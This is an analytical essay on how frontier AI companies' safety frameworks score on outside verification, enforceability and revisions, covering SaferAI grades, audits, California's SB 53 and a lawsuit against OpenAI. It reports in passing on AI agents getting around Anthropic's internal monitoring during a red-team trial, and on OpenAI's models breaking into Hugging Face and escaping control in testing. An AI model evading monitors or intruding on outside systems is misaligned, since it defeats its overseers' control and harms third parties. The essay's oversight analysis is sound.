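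Suppose the tests were too easy, and the model can help someone make a biological weapon in a way nobody tried. Anthropic would still get a clean report, because it completed every step. The reviewer wouldn't have judged whether the threshold was at the right level or whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic could also fail the review even if the model were harmless, for instance by sending the board its report a week late.

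A clean report would still be useful, because outsiders can spot only some broken promises without an auditor. For example, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. But outsiders can't see whether Anthropic's board received a report, a step that gives more people a chance to catch a mistake. How useful a clean report is also depends on what the reviewer could see, which Anthropic didn't specify.

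Anthropic planned a more substantial check on its security, with audits that it expected to include independent validation of its threat modelling and tests by well-known experts in breaking into systems. But it committed only to developing plans for these audits, so it scored 25% for outside verification of its security.

### Outside tests and who controls the results

Companies can score low even when outsiders test their models, because SaferAI grades what companies promise, and most promise very little. OpenAI leads the Future of Life Institute's domain on risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of external testers. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) documents that OpenAI works with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" and that Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", so either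 company could skip outside testing without breaking its word.

No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders review its testing methods. Magic got 25% because it consults outside experts when it develops its tests and takes advice from outsiders before it changes the benchmarks behind its thresholds. Reviewing the method matters because repeating a badly designed test will probably produce the same misleading result.

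Anthropic scored highest on having outsiders repeat tests, with 50% for both tests of models and tests of safeguards. Its safeguards score came from a commitment to share its evaluation materials publicly. This lets others repeat a test but doesn't ensure that anyone will. OpenAI scored 25% on both. It commits to having outsiders test its safeguards only if good testing is available and it considers the testing necessary.

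Outside verification of security and misuse safeguards is even rarer. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models rated "High", but gives no such detail for "Critical" models, whose theft would be more dangerous. Stronger commitments would raise a company's score on SaferAI's rubric. For example, Anthropic's total would rise by more than four points if it scored 90% for verification in both areas.

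All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside findings. To earn points, a company would have to commit to letting external evaluators write their reports independently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters. Companies usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Companies can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. A reader who sees a favourable report therefore can't tell whether the company held back an unfavourable one.

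A company could add this promise to its framework in a sentence or two, with an exception for sensitive information. SaferAI's scoring gives it almost no incentive to do so, because the criterion makes up less than 0.2% of the total score.

### Why companies are cautious

Outside reviews take up staff time, and reviewers may see trade secrets and security details, including some unrelated to their review. They may also uncover misconduct that damages a company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge all of these concerns. There are also too few qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues worry that rapid growth in auditing could lower the quality of audits or turn them into box-ticking.

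Brundage and colleagues reply that AI companies can protect confidential information with arrangements borrowed from other industries. A company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The auditor could then publish a redacted report and give the full version to the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

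The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and suggest that organisations with different expertise work together on an audit. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and SaferAI, so they may be more optimistic about audits than the companies are.

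Even a good auditor can't yet rule out that a company has deceived it about something important. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule this out only at the highest. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. Companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them.

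These difficulties are good reasons to be careful about how much access outsiders get, but they don't explain as well why seven companies scored 10% or less for external audits. A reviewer who checks whether a company followed its own procedures mostly needs internal records, not the model's weights. Anthropic promised such a review even though it has as many secrets to protect as most of its competitors. The shortage of auditors better explains conditional wording like OpenAI's, although a company could commit to outside testing except when no qualified tester is available.

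### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who get access similar to an employee's. He called them key to verifying that AI companies follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment.

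Two trials had taken place by then. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

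An auditor reviewing only paperwork could have confirmed that Anthropic had a monitoring system and that staff followed the rules for using it, without discovering what the trial showed, which is that an agent could get around it. But the trial consisted of one person examining part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks, so it can't show that the rest works.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to start with three areas: how they monitor their own AI agents, what they allow those agents to do, and whether their models behave as intended. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluators would say whether the missing parts affected their conclusions. If a company wrote these terms into its framework, it would have a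 good answer to SaferAI's criterion on interference.

This would mainly test whether safeguards work, especially those against loss of control, where the frameworks are weakest. Amodei's stated aim was to check whether companies do what they say. Neither plan would necessarily have outsiders judge whether a company's capability thresholds are at the right level.

No score reflects the pledges yet. SaferAI had closed its assessment by February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. The pledges are also newer than the frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is from July, and OpenAI's main framework is from April 2025. SaferAI grades only frameworks, so it would not give either company points for embedded evaluators until that company added them to its framework.

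Lawmakers have started to require some outside checks. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet the law's requirements on frameworks. One requirement is to publish a framework that describes how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A company that wrote that it uses outside evaluators "as appropriate" might well pass this part of the audit, because this requirement obliges it to describe its approach but not necessarily to have a good one.

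## Why do they score low on enforceability?

A commitment is enforceable if an outsider could tell that the company had broken it and someone inside or outside the company could then make it comply. The frameworks are weak on both counts. Many of the most important promises leave the company a way out, and most frameworks name nobody who could overrule the chief executive.

### Firm and optional promises

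In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 safety level requires. xAI wrote in its August 2025 framework that it "may notify" law enforcement. Both clauses fall under SaferAI's criterion on sharing information with governments and other companies, where Anthropic scored 90% and xAI 25%.

If neither company told the authorities about a dangerous model, Anthropic would have broken its promise, and officials could confirm that they never received a notice. xAI would not have broken its promise, because it said only that it "may" notify them. This difference in wording doesn't explain the whole gap between the scores, because Anthropic also promised to share worrying findings about weapons with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

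Some companies keep their options open by postponing the details. Google DeepMind, for example, describes "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" to the risks it encounters. An outsider can't accuse it of doing less than it promised, because it hasn't yet said what it will do.

SaferAI marks down discretionary language but has no fixed deduction for it, so a score doesn't show how binding a commitment is. For example, G42, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored 50% for defining their safeguards against misuse. G42 sets out its safeguards in detail for three of its four capability levels, while OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" without committing to them and Google DeepMind lists measures that it "may include".

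### Promises to stop

The wording matters most when a company's safeguards fall short and it has to decide whether to stop. SaferAI grades whether the company would put development on hold until its safeguards were good enough, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total score. Four companies share the top score of 50% on this criterion, each with a different weakness.

| Company | Commitment | Weakness |
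|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at the Critical level | Doesn't cover withdrawing a model that is already in use |
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models, and to withdraw a model as a last resort | Vaguer about models in use, where it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
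| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Leaves the decision to xAI, even when the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic scored 25%, Google DeepMind and Naver scored 10%, and Cohere scored 0%. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause on its own.

Stelling and colleagues seem to have scored xAI generously. They gave it the same score as Meta, although Meta would have to stop if a model met its condition, while xAI could keep its system running without breaking its commitments. METR's count of halting conditions shows even less of the variation. Google DeepMind is one of six companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but its 10% score suggests that these conditions wouldn't commit it to much.

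Outsiders would also struggle to catch a company breaking even a firm promise to halt development, because they can see when it releases a model but not when it trains one. The people who would have to halt development usually also decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, left "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

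### Who could overrule the chief executive?

Banks and other high-risk businesses separate the people who take risks from those who assess them, so that commercial pressure doesn't determine every decision. Few AI companies describe anything similar in their frameworks.

| What the graders looked for | Median | Best score | Companies with 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 |
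| A risk committee of senior managers | 0% | 90% (G42) | 10 |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 10% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | 7 |
| Internal auditors involved in AI governance | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) | 9 |
| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 0% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 9 |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) | 11 |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | 5% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) | 7 |

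Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and makes sure work on the policy has enough resources. In a bank, the "first line" makes business decisions and the "second line" advises and challenges it. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell which line Anthropic's officer belongs to, which matters because an officer who helps make a decision is badly placed to challenge it afterwards.

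G42's Frontier AI Governance Board has a similar limitation. Despite its name, it consists of managers. They receive the results of the company's capability tests at least every six months. The group can bring together expertise from different departments, but G42 scored 0% for oversight by its board of directors.

OpenAI and Naver give their boards more power. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, demand information, and order a different course of action. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Naver came second to last overall, so a low total doesn't mean every part of a framework is weak.

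Microsoft did best on internal audit, though it isn't clear whether its auditors would judge the risks and safeguards or only check that staff followed procedures.

NVIDIA scored 0% on the criteria for a risk officer, a risk committee, internal audit and a board committee. If it adopted its peers' best provision for each, its total score would rise from 16% to about 21%.

Staff are another check, since they may know about a breach long before outsiders do. At Anthropic, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to the board, so the officer can't simply suppress them. xAI's whistleblower protections also cover reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI has a whistleblower policy, but it scored only 25% because it doesn't promise in its framework that it won't retaliate.

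### OpenAI's framework clause by clause

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined these powers more closely using affordance theory, which describes how an object makes actions easier or harder for particular people. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry.

They treated version 2 of OpenAI's framework as such an object and looked at how its clauses affect the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They gave each clause one or more of six codes: request or demand an action; encourage, discourage or refuse one that somebody wants to take; or allow it. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest codes because nobody can work around them.

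| What the clause provides | How Coggins and colleagues coded it |
|---|---|
| The leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group | Requests that the leadership alone decide who carries out risk evaluations |
| The leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, with oversight from the board committee | Allows the leadership to reject advice; requests that it answer to the board committee |
| The leadership can decide without the group | Allows the leadership to bypass evaluations; refuses the group any power to block this |
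| The group tries to recommend "targeted and non-disruptive" measures | Requests advice that causes little disruption |
| The board can reverse a decision | Requests that the board intervene when necessary |

Coggins and colleagues found no clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that requires a safety measure. In their tables, the only action the framework rules out is the Safety Advisory Group blocking the company's leadership. They concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation.

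Coggins and colleagues' conclusion is partly a result of their method. One reason they give is that OpenAI's framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", so the company could ignore it. But that is true of every framework, even one that required a company to shut down a dangerous model within an hour. They analysed only OpenAI's framework, so they can't show whether a stricter one would have received a stronger code.

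They also found that the framework prioritises evaluation of only three of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This sounds worse than it is, because the catalogue includes toxic content, unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a document about catastrophic risks would leave out by design.

Another finding is that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" abilities to cause severe harm. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels in Version 2 because they had played no practical part in its work. It had already released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks. "Allows" seems more accurate to me, since removing a label doesn't give the company a new reason to release anything.

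The analysis is more useful on who can stop whom. SaferAI scored OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee highly because the company has an expert group and a board with real powers, but the group can only advise, and nothing obliges the board to use its powers. Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would, partly because the board tried to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, to account in 2023 and failed. They also object that Altman helps lead the committee that oversees him. He did when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, but he left it that September.

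I think SaferAI is closer to the truth about the board. In most promises, "may" lets a company avoid acting, but in a clause about the board's authority over management, it gives the board a power. A board can't sensibly promise in advance to overrule its chief executive.

Coggins and colleagues also quote the conditions under which OpenAI could lower its safeguards because a competitor had released a dangerous model. OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, judge that its own change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, share information to support this claim, and acknowledge the change publicly. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change, but for most of the other conditions they would depend on OpenAI's judgement and on what it chose to share.

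### A million dollars per violation

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of Senate Bill 53, now makes frameworks legally enforceable. A large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if the company fails to publish a required document or report a safety incident, so it can't avoid the law by publishing nothing. Only the state's attorney general can sue under this section, so a customer or competitor who notices a broken commitment can only report it.

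Companies may face less legal risk if their promises are vague. A company that promises to test its models every three months and then takes four has broken its framework. If another company promises to test "regularly" and does so once a year, a court might decide that once a year isn't regular, but the attorney general would have a much harder case. SaferAI would score the first company's schedule far higher, even though that company runs a greater risk of a fine.

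Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed commitments can create legal liability, but they argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability. They add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If a company misses one deadline for five models, for example, a court might count one violation or five.

A single fine of $1 million would also have little effect on Anthropic or OpenAI. About half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026 was linked to the two companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Many fines, or the publicity of a court finding that a company had broken its own safety rules, might matter more.

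Other parts of the law make breaches easier to discover. According to the National Law Review, companies have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also have an anonymous channel for internal reports, and the law prohibits retaliation against staff who report safety risks or violations. These duties apply even if a company's framework hardly mentions whistleblowers. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish annual reports on incidents until January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

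### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first big test in court relied on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. This report and those by the Los Angeles Times, NPR and the Associated Press don't mention a claim that OpenAI broke its framework under Senate Bill 53.

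The California Department of Justice had already announced in September, when it subpoenaed OpenAI, that it was also monitoring whether AI companies complied with Californian law in general (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer cases. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

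The state could get around some of the weaknesses of Senate Bill 53 by suing companies for misleading the public about safety. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). For instance, he says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. Such a lawsuit concerns the impression a company gives of its safety work, so careful use of "may" in its framework might not protect it.

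The possible consequences are also larger than a fine under Senate Bill 53 for breaking a promise. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers risky. If the state wins, companies may have more to fear from general consumer and nuisance law than from the penalty written for frameworks. If it loses, the wording of the frameworks will matter more.

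### The case for flexibility

Many people at AI companies would object that SaferAI is grading a research plan as if it were a contract. Nobody knows yet which tests and safeguards will work for models that don't exist, and a company that commits to the wrong ones may have to choose between breaking its commitment and wasting effort. Strict rules can also distort judgement, because if a company has to stop work as soon as a model reaches a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't reached it.

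Stelling and colleagues take this objection seriously and distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. In a good framework for learning, a company might describe a method it wants to try, admit that the method may fail and leave staff free to replace it. That framework would score badly with SaferAI, because an outsider couldn't say in advance what the company had to do. A framework full of fixed deadlines and numbers could score well and still commit the company to a bad method. Stelling and colleagues find that today's frameworks are better suited to learning, but don't say which purpose frameworks should serve.

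I find the case for flexibility convincing for safeguards and some thresholds, but not for most of the gaps in governance. A company can appoint a risk officer, protect whistleblowers and give its board final authority without knowing how dangerous its next model will be. These arrangements might even make flexibility safer, since someone other than the chief executive could object when a company misused that flexibility.

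A company could also commit to using a particular safeguard or, if it chooses another, publishing its reasons within 30 days. Staff could still change course, and outsiders could tell whether the company had kept its promise, because it would have to either use the safeguard or publish an explanation.

Companies could also write a separate document for each purpose, as Anthropic has partly done with its compliance framework. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of that framework because they found the policy more comprehensive. Separate documents could let a company experiment without turning every idea into a legal duty, but the company might then put its most ambitious promises in the document that nobody can enforce.

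## Did scores rise or fall when companies revised their frameworks?

Anthropic scored 82% in the first outside grading in 2023 and 34% in SaferAI's March 2026 assessment. The lower score doesn't mean that its safety policy got worse, because the criteria, the scale and the text being graded had all changed. In 2023, reviewers checked a policy statement against British government guidance, while SaferAI graded a framework against practices from other high-risk industries.

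Amazon's overall score fell even though its promises improved in two areas. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58%, taking off points because it neither considered sharing more information with governments nor committed to third-party audits. Amazon later wrote a framework that partly addresses both. Stelling and colleagues gave that framework 75% for sharing information with governments and other companies and 50% for external audits, but only 18% overall.

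The same grader has rarely applied the same criteria to both the old and new versions of a framework, which is necessary to tell how a revision changed its score.

### SaferAI's scores before and after two revisions

The best opportunity to compare scores before and after revisions came in 2025. SaferAI published new ratings in July, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes as covering 65 criteria on a scale from 0% to 100%, like the later SaferAI assessment. xAI then revised its framework in August and Google DeepMind in September. An earlier version of the SaferAI paper, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded the frameworks available in October. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't revise theirs between July and October, so they can serve as a rough control group.

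The July scores in this table come from TIME.

| Company | July 2025 | Earlier version of the paper | March 2026 version | Revision between the first two gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 35% | 34% | None |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 33% | None |
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 21% | None |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 20% | Version 3.0, September |
| xAI | 18% | 17% | 16% | Risk Management Framework, August |

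xAI lost two points, and Google DeepMind's total stayed the same. But Anthropic and Meta each lost a point although SaferAI was grading the same text, so at most about one point of xAI's fall stands out.

Scores for single dimensions moved even more without a revision. Between the two versions of the paper, Meta's score for risk analysis and evaluation fell from 30% to 27% and OpenAI's rose from 25% to 28%. Neither company had changed its document, so SaferAI must have changed its judgement on some criteria. A reader who saw only Meta's two scores might have concluded that the company had weakened its framework.

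### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

The totals don't show several clear changes in wording. Stelling and colleagues list the passages that lowered the two companies' scores, though they don't give the old and new scores for each criterion.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Where the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | It "may also provide" outside red teams with unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks of safeguards; external audits |
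| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement | Incident response; information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" through red teaming and new threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring after release would draw on four named kinds of evidence, such as attempts at misuse | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
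| Google DeepMind | AI research is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | It is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Capability thresholds; risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Two thresholds for cyberattacks, with numerical benchmarks | One threshold | Capability thresholds; risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | No comparison with competitors | A marginal-risk clause | Risk tolerance |
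| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

xAI's February draft would have had outsiders try to break its safeguards, whereas the August version may let them read a fuller description of those safeguards. A description won't reveal a flaw that xAI itself has missed. The February promises may also have been easier to make because the draft applied only to future models that xAI wasn't yet developing.

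xAI's total hardly moved because each criterion carries little weight. External audits make up 2.5% of SaferAI's total, and xAI now scores 10% for them. If it had scored 50% in February, the drop would have lowered its total by one point. The weakened promise on outside verification of misuse safeguards may not have lowered the total at all, because a low score on that criterion doesn't count against a company.

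The same applies to Google DeepMind. Describing a risk tolerance in words makes up about 2.3% of the total, so a fall from 25% to the current 10% would have lowered the total by a third of a point. Its score for monitoring safeguards is 50% after the revision, and no company scores higher. For the revision to have lowered that score, the old text must have rated at least 75% by the same standard, the next step up on SaferAI's seven-step scale.

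Google DeepMind probably also gained points somewhere, since five changes lowered its scores and its total stayed at 20%. Stelling and colleagues list only the changes that lowered scores, so they don't show where it gained. The gain may have come from covering more risks. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Covering the main known risks makes up 5% of SaferAI's total, and Google DeepMind scores 75% there. If it had scored 50% before, the improvement would have added 1.25 percentage points to its total, enough to offset several small losses. The total can therefore stay the same when a framework covers more risks but commits the company to less on each.

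### Weaker promises, vaguer texts and lessons learned

A company's score can fall after a revision because the company promises less, publishes less about what it does, or has learned that an old promise was a mistake. SaferAI's rubric doesn't distinguish between these reasons, since in all three cases outsiders have less to hold the company to.

xAI's change from "immediately" to "may notify" is a weaker promise. xAI might still call the police as quickly as before, but it no longer has to.

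Google DeepMind more likely just published a vaguer description of its three councils. They may still meet every month and decide the same things, but outsiders can no longer tell, and they couldn't point it out if a council were left out of a decision.

The threshold for AI research is harder to classify. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave the example of a doubling in the pace of progress and named the years to compare it with. It later replaced the figure with the word "historical", which doesn't specify the baseline years either. Perhaps its researchers found that they couldn't measure a doubling, or that it was the wrong level to worry about, but then I'd expect the company to explain the problem or propose a better number.

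OpenAI's removal of its "low" and "medium" risk levels looks more like learning, because the company gave a reason and kept the two levels that trigger safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues accept that companies should be able to correct mistakes, and that a company can shorten its public text while improving its internal practice. They complain that some companies weakened their wording without publishing a change log or giving a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. They worry about this most when a company changes its framework shortly before a major release.

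### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy two weeks after SaferAI's first rating, which Chow reported as 2.2 out of 5. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that it was applying the lessons of the first year and that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced defined tests and safeguards with descriptions of what it wanted them to achieve. Some asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility now that it knew more about the risks.

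SaferAI's score for Anthropic had fallen to 35% by July 2025, according to TIME. Anthropic's earlier score was 2.2 out of five, which would be 44% if converted directly to a percentage. TIME gives Meta's old score as 14%, which suggests that the old scores can be converted this way.

This fall can't be attributed to the October revision, because Anthropic revised its policy twice more before July and SaferAI began considering only frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the two companies whose scores fell, had both published safety research that no longer counted. The largest rises were at xAI, from 0% to 18%, and Meta, from 14% to 22%, both of which had published their first frameworks in the meantime. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives the same figures for Meta. The change of method could have produced much of this pattern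 by itself.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson made a similar objection, telling TIME that the reports didn't take into account all of the company's safety efforts. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, agreed that Google did some good safety research, but said it made few solid commitments in its policies. Both can be right, because SaferAI was grading the company's commitments rather than all of its safety work.

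Campos blamed one revision for part of the fall in Anthropic's score, and told TIME it was "very bad process." In May 2025, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed its commitment to deal with insider threats by the time it released models of that calibre. Insider threats are people with legitimate access who might steal a model or help someone else do so.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month, so it narrowed the requirement just before it would have had to meet it. It may have discovered while preparing the safeguards that the old requirement was unrealistic. But it may also have wanted to avoid both the burden of keeping its promise and the embarrassment of breaking it. For people to believe the first explanation, Anthropic had to give its reasons at the time, and it did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

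### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, on February 24, 2026. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0.

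Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk from AI depends on all the companies at the frontier, so one company can't bring it down to an acceptable level by itself. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would fall behind while its competitors kept building the same dangerous abilities.

The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on how the risks from different companies combine. Suppose five companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. If the risks simply add up, a pause by one company lowers the total from about 5% to 4%, which removes a fifth of the risk. But if the other four take over the paused company's customers and staff, the total might stay close to 5%, or even rise if the company that paused was the most careful of the five. Anthropic's argument is much stronger in this second case.

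But the old promise was also meant to influence other companies. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the policy encouraged others to adopt somewhat similar standards, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies introduced classifiers against biological weapons much like its own. This complicates Anthropic's argument, because if competitors followed it when it made strict promises, they may also follow it when it withdraws them.

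Anthropic also reports that its ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible overall. It concluded that it shouldn't bind itself to stop when others would carry on, not that ambitious safeguards never work. This is a lesson of a sort, but about competitors' behaviour, and critics could have predicted in 2023 that a unilateral pause would be expensive.

In Anthropic's defence, its old promise to pause was never absolute. The company could always revise its policy, and version 2.2 contained a marginal-risk clause. Anthropic writes in the introduction to version 3.0 that it had always intended the policy to be a "living document". But to use the old clause, Anthropic had to show that a competitor had already created the danger, and dropping the commitment removes that requirement.

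Anthropic also published extensive reasoning with version 3.0, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at other companies. They think this proves that companies can revise their frameworks more transparently. Explaining the change doesn't restore the promise, but it lets critics dispute the company's reasons without having to guess what they are.

The index panel was more critical. Its reviewers called the industry's retreat from pause commitments a "moving goalpost", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its decision. One reviewer described Anthropic's new position as "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do. Reviewers also found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and that Meta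 had backslid.

The companies' 2026 public statements have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. They did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. These conditions fit Anthropic's view that the problem is collective, but they also mean that no company has to pause until a very difficult agreement is reached.

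SaferAI's weights allow a rough estimate of how the change would affect the total score. If Anthropic's score for putting development on hold, its most famous promise, fell from 50% to 10% and nothing else changed, its total would drop by 1.3 points to about 33.0%. Anthropic would then lose first place to OpenAI, which has 33.3%.

Even that fall is uncertain, because Anthropic might lose no points if SaferAI graded a promise to consider a pause as generously as it graded xAI's use of "may".

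### OpenAI's changes in both directions

SaferAI introduced its 65 criteria after OpenAI had replaced the beta version of its framework, and never scored the beta on them. But SaferAI's early review of the beta covers some of the same provisions as its later scores for version 2.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New categories of risk | A dedicated workstream to find and add them | No such process; 0% |
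| Frequency of testing | Whenever effective computing power doubled | No fixed schedule; 0% |
| Publishing test results | SaferAI asked for a commitment | A commitment to publish results for major deployments; 75% for public reporting |
| Power of the board | It could overrule the chief executive | It can still reverse decisions; 90% |

OpenAI's revision dropped two of the provisions SaferAI had liked best. Even a 75% score for the old testing schedule would have brought OpenAI about level with Anthropic.

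Losing the workstream on new risks matters more than its weight suggests. Stelling and colleagues cite the workstream as evidence that the industry-wide gap "has not always existed". They also point out that methods for open-ended red teaming exist in the research literature, and that the 2025 paper behind their criteria treats OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-4o as a starting point for a structured search. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody knows how to look for unknown risks. OpenAI may well still do this work without promising to, in which case its published framework has become vaguer.

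OpenAI adopted a commitment that SaferAI had asked for. SaferAI's criticism may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had already made a similar commitment and regulators were also interested in one.

SaferAI's March figures and the Summer 2026 index don't cover OpenAI's latest rewrite of its framework, announced in August 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face. Stricter monitoring of training runs would improve the weakest part of OpenAI's safeguards, but a higher score would depend on whether OpenAI commits to the monitoring or writes only that it "may" do it.

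### Meta's second framework

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. SaferAI's 21% score is for the first version, so the main outside judgement of the second comes from the index panel, which gave it a mixed review. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, and reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with loss of control. But reviewers also criticised Meta for narrowing which risks the framework covers, leaving thresholds undisclosed, and giving the board no power over deployment decisions.

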